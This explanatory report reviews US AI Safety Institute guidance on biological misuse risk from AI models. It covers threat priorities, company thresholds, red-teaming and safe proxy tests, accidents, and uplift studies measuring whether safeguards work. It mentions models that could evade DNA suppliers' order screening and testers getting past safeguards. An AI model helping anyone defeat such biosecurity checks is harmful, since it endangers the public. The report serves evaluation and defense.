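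If the information is already public, though, a chatbot adds little for a trained scientist. The concern is strongest for people who couldn't find or follow the information alone, so a developer would need to test with novices. The request is also in slight tension with the advice to avoid lists of pathogens, although Hanke and colleagues gave smallpox and influenza only as examples. The existing scenario arguably already covers extinct pathogens, so the edit would mainly have made sure developers noticed them.

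### Objections to putting pandemics first

Pannu and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their order of priority departs from traditional biosafety, which pays more attention to smaller, more common risks. They argued that toxins and diseases that don't spread are self-limited, while a pandemic can overwhelm health systems everywhere. They also argued that a narrow focus would protect research, because developers could restrict a few worrying models and leave the rest alone. In December 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security likewise told NIST that many chemical and biological models couldn't cause pandemic-scale harm, and that not all models would need safety measures.

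*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) challenges the premise that AI adds much to the danger. It found that the evidence available at the time didn't support popular fears about AI and biology, and it called for analysis of every step needed for an attack, including getting materials, skills and facilities. Later evidence has weakened that finding. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of what AI agents can do in biology, found that models already match or exceed experts on certain tasks. Analysis of every step is still needed, because a high score on one doesn't show that an attacker could complete the others.

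Developers could instead test first for capabilities that defeat existing safeguards or reduce human oversight, such as the ability to evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) puts these at the top of its ranking, which is based on what capabilities can do, how accessible they are and how bad the consequences could be. The case for this order is that defeating a check like the DNA suppliers' could help with many different attacks, including some that would never cause a pandemic.

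### What thresholds prioritize

In 2025, Pannu and colleagues quoted thresholds from early company policies, which have since changed. One version of OpenAI's "critical" level covered a model that helped an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helped anyone create a known one, or completed the work without human intervention. This split between new and known threats resembles the Center's, but OpenAI's known threats included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic's threshold was a 25% gain in accuracy over using Google alone on a set of questions about bioweapons, which does not identify the harms that matter most.

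Meta's more recent thresholds combine the size of the harm with the skill of the attacker. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), CB1 concerns medium-impact chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and CB2 concerns high-impact biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled people. CB2 is closer to the Center's concerns, but it doesn't separate extinct pathogens from new ones. Neither description mentions a novice with a high-impact weapon, the case that makes extinct pathogens most worrying, though a model that could help with that would presumably cross both thresholds. The Meta model performed no better on the report's tests than comparable open models.

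Governments had not settled the order either. As of May 2025, according to Pannu and colleagues, neither the US nor the UK had released standard methods for testing biological risks. Bloomfield and colleagues had argued in *AI and biosecurity* (2024) that governments should require tests of advanced biological models for pandemic-level risks before release. Developers now share some tests, such as *ABC-Bench*, which major AI firms use before releasing models. But the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reports in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that companies often still define the scope of outside testing themselves.

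## Accidents, laboratory tests and proof that safeguards work

In September 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned that AI 800-1 could itself lead to dangerous experiments. If a red team found that a model could apparently design a more harmful virus, the surest way to check whether the design worked would be to make the virus. The Center thought developers might feel pressure to prove that such a finding was real, which could increase the number of experiments in the two categories that the DURC/PEPP policy covers.

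The Center gave no example of a developer doing this, but the worry is plausible because, in the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to follow up unclear or worrying results with "more costly and precise measurements". That could mean a longer study with more people for a chatbot, or laboratory work for a biological model.

### How red-teaming a biological model differs

The Center drew here on an August 2024 article by John Halstead, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Unlike most chatbots, a biological model may produce dangerous knowledge that nobody had before. A successful test can therefore create hazardous information that someone could steal or publish. The testers may also need to run a risky experiment to confirm that a design does what they fear.

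The Center asked for four remedies, and the institute's two drafts dealt with them very differently.

| The Center's request, September 2024 | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Use safe proxy tests | Already suggested them | Explained them at length in Appendices C and D |
| Follow the DURC/PEPP policy, and have partner laboratories follow it | Not among the recommendations | Cited the policy, and told laboratory studies to follow all applicable rules |
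| Set security and publication rules for red-teaming biological models | Advised publishing only what is safe | Advised sharing some results with a limited group, but set no security standard for them |
| Cover accidents, or limit the title to deliberate misuse | Excluded accidents in an endnote | Excluded them in a footnote, and gave them one sentence in Appendix D |

### The tests in Appendix D

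Appendix D describes four types of evaluation. An automated benchmark is a set of questions, usually hundreds or thousands, that a computer can run quickly. In an assistant task evaluation, testers ask the model for help with a specific task and grade its answer. In an expert assessment, specialists judge the model's answers or question it as an attacker might. An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without the model.

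Uplift studies either use computer tasks, ask people to plan an attack from start to finish without carrying out any of it, or take place in a laboratory. The U.S. AI Safety Institute considered uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessment because they measure what people can do.

The institute also sorted tests by how they relate to the misuse that worries the developer.

| Relation to the real misuse task | What the developer tests | What the result can show |
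|---|---|---|
| Close match | Essentially the task an attacker would attempt | The most direct evidence, but the test may be dangerous |
| Safe proxy | A harmless task that needs the same abilities | Comparable evidence, if the abilities really are the same |
| Subtask | One difficult step of the larger task | Failure suggests the model couldn't help with the whole |
| Similar capabilities | A task that experts think needs similar skills | Rough evidence, which weakens as the tasks diverge |
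| Simpler task | Something easier and loosely related | Failure is reassuring, but success says little |

Simpler tasks were already losing their value in January 2025, because the best models often matched human experts on them.

A developer that can't run laboratory tests could compare its model with one whose risks are better understood. In the institute's example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives people enough help to make a virus. Model B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory problems, so its developer concludes that B's risk is manageable. This is unconvincing, because B could be much less helpful than A and still be dangerous. A comparison with a model already shown to be safe would be better evidence.

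### Close-match tests on dangerous agents

Hanke and colleagues approved of replacing dangerous tests with comparable, safer ones, but thought the wording was too weak. The institute had written that organizations "typically find it valuable" to use safe proxies when the task is making a dangerous agent, which describes what organizations do without explaining why others should do the same. The appendix also describes closely matched laboratory work as typically the most reliable evidence, so a developer that wanted the strongest case could read it as a reason to run the dangerous test.

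The Center wanted NIST to recommend against close-match tests on pathogens and to explain that an accident could infect people and that the tests would leave behind protocols an attacker could follow. This request seems right, and developers would lose little by avoiding such tests, since NIST itself thought safe proxies could provide comparable insights.

Safe proxies work less well for new designs. Even if a model designs a harmless virus that works, its dangerous designs might not work. The Center acknowledged in 2024 that it wasn't clear how to test safely whether a biological model could design entirely new molecules for use in a pathogen. The institute listed the same difficulty among its challenges.

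Developers will therefore have some findings they can't safely confirm. The guidance could have relieved the pressure on them by stating that they may add safeguards without first proving a suspected danger is real. Appendix D comes close by advising caution when test results conflict.

### The DURC/PEPP policy

The Center wanted developers that sought laboratory confirmation to follow the DURC/PEPP policy or require their partner laboratories to. This would have mattered most for privately funded companies, because the policy worked mainly through federal research funding. In the second draft, the institute said laboratory studies should follow "all applicable" oversight frameworks and noted that the policy might restrict what developers could disclose. It didn't ask companies outside the policy to follow it voluntarily.

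On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. He directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Appendix D still cites the May 2024 version, so a developer using the draft now would have to check separately which federal rules apply.

### Protecting the results

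The second draft largely meets the Center's request for a publication policy. The institute suggested that developers could publish their general methods and broad categories of attacker. It advised more care with detailed scenarios, newly discovered routes to harm and information about specific pathogens, which might be suitable only for a limited group. It also warned that pieces of information could be more dangerous together than separately.

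NIST's guidance didn't say how that group should protect the information it received. Objective 3 covers theft of the model and of information that would help someone re-create it, but not theft of a red team's notes on a pathogen. Hanke and colleagues asked NIST to add that such information and any platform for sharing it need appropriate cybersecurity. A shared platform would be an especially attractive target because it would hold many developers' most sensitive findings.

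### Accidental harm

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that a well-meaning user could accidentally produce something harmful, or a developer could cause an accident while checking a model's output in a laboratory. The Center also pointed out that Biden's order asked for guidelines on the safety, security and trustworthiness of models and didn't limit them to deliberate misuse.

The institute kept accidents out of scope but moved the exclusion from an endnote, where the Center had complained it was "buried", to a footnote on the page about scope. It kept "Misuse Risk" in the title and did not add "deliberate". Appendix D addresses accidents in one sentence, which says that organizations "may also consider" unintentional harm from researchers or organizations that lack safety expertise or oversight.

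In March 2025 Hanke and colleagues asked for more prominent and detailed advice on accidents. They expected accidents to make up a significant share of cases of harm because the overwhelming majority of people use these models for good purposes. For example, a model could give a researcher instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic.

The Center gave no figures, but its reasoning about how often accidents happen is plausible. That reasoning is less informative about how severe they would be. Most laboratory accidents would probably do less damage than a successful attack, unless the agent could spread.

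Accidents also call for different safeguards. A check on institutional affiliation wouldn't stop the researcher in the Center's example, who works at a real laboratory. Training a model to refuse harmful requests wouldn't help either, since the request looks harmless. The researcher needs accurate answers and clear warnings. These differences are a reason to prefer the Center's earlier suggestion of a separate document to its 2025 request to expand the discussion in the threat profiles, which are built around an attacker.

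### Measuring whether safeguards reduce risk

Appendix D highlights four kinds of safeguard. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests. It can detect and block attempted misuse, or give different users different levels of access. It can also work with outside companies, such as DNA suppliers, that can stop an attack later.

All of these safeguards have drawbacks or limits. Filtering, for instance, can hinder legitimate research. The Center asked how developers would know which safeguards reduce risk. It also wanted Appendix D to link safeguards to levels of harm. The appendix links access controls only to its three use profiles.

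Both drafts already told developers to gather evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asked for "reliable evidence" in the first draft and only "evidence" in the second, which also suggested that red teams test a model with and without its safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise proposed, in its March 2025 comment, a new practice for evaluating how well efforts to identify and reduce misuse work.

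The Center proposed that uplift studies include groups using versions of the model with different levels of safeguarding. This would give a way to measure how much the safeguards reduce the help a typical novice gets, which red teams don't measure when they show that a skilled tester can get past a safeguard.

In the invented example below, three groups of 100 novices attempt the same safe proxy task, all with internet access.

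| Group | Successes out of 100 | Uplift over the no-model group |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | – |
| Model with safeguards | 15 | 5 percentage points |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 20 percentage points |

The safeguards remove 15 of the 20 points of uplift, or three-quarters. Without the no-model group, the developer would know only that safeguards cut the success rate from 30% to 15%, not what share of the uplift they removed. The same cut would have removed all the uplift if 15 people in the no-model group had succeeded, but only half if none had.

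Chance could also affect the results, even with 300 people. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, runs from about 4 to 26 points for the reduction due to safeguards and from about –4 to 14 points for the uplift that remains. The developer could say with some confidence that the safeguards help, but not that the remaining uplift is small. The size of the remaining uplift matters more for deciding whether to release the model.

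The design also conflicts with the Center's advice to use safe proxies for dangerous tasks. A well-made safeguard should allow help with harmless tasks, so testing it on a harmless proxy could make it look useless. Researchers could set the safeguard to block the proxy task, but they would then have to assume that it works equally well on the dangerous one.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026), a more recent attempt to measure safeguards, used benchmark questions instead of people. It tested whether six configurations of biology assistants restricted risky requests while leaving legitimate ones alone. Two passed the initial test, but because of the behavior of the Claude Opus model they shared rather than the safeguards added to it. On 104 new pairs of questions, the system still treated risky and harmless requests differently, but it interfered with more of the harmless ones than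 the 20% limit allowed. Mahato concluded that the evidence didn't show a reduction in biological risk.

### What laboratory uplift studies have found

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common, harmless procedure with bacteria. Five could use the internet, and five could use the internet plus OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only group and three in the AI group finished. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, and experts helped participants who got stuck.

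The pilot is more useful for its advice on choosing a task. Romero-Severson and colleagues' first priority was that nothing hazardous should result even if a novice makes a likely mistake. They also wanted a task that few people could complete without AI, because otherwise AI would have little room to improve the results. They thought researchers should concentrate on detailed observations instead of statistical significance. Appendix D, by contrast, calls for enough participants to rule out worrying effects.

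The strongest laboratory evidence comes from a randomized trial with 153 novices (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

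Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did get further, with more people completing the step in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

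This doesn't show that the models were harmless. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The models are also long out of date, and participants didn't have to obtain their own materials or set up a laboratory.

The trial also had no group using safeguarded models. The AI group used models with their safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, turned off, so the results don't measure how well those filters work. They do show how hard the Center's design would be to carry out in a laboratory. If an eight-week trial with 153 people can't establish how much an unrestricted model helps, adding a third group of similar size probably wouldn't show how much of that help a safeguard removes. Counting completed steps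 would give researchers more data than counting people who finish, and Appendix D also advises using several measures.

Laboratory studies carry their own risk of accidents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, recommends an ethics review and an expert advisory board, and Hong and colleagues had both.

Studies done on computers or paper cost less than laboratory studies, but their results can be very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer and laboratory studies. A safeguard that removed most of the uplift on a written test might therefore have a different effect in a laboratory.

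Studies done on paper can at least accommodate three groups. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write attack plans, which experts then graded. One group had only public tools, another had an AI model from the start, and a third began without the model and then used it to revise their plans. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The groups differed in whether and when they could use the model, so the study didn't test safeguards, but a similar design could.

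The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, relying only on either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The report acknowledges a small sample, a significant outlier and no statistically significant result, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because Beam's developer left out the comparison with no model, so the results don't show how well the novices would have done without one. Any good plan a participant wrote would also be worth stealing, which illustrates the Center's concern about sensitive results.
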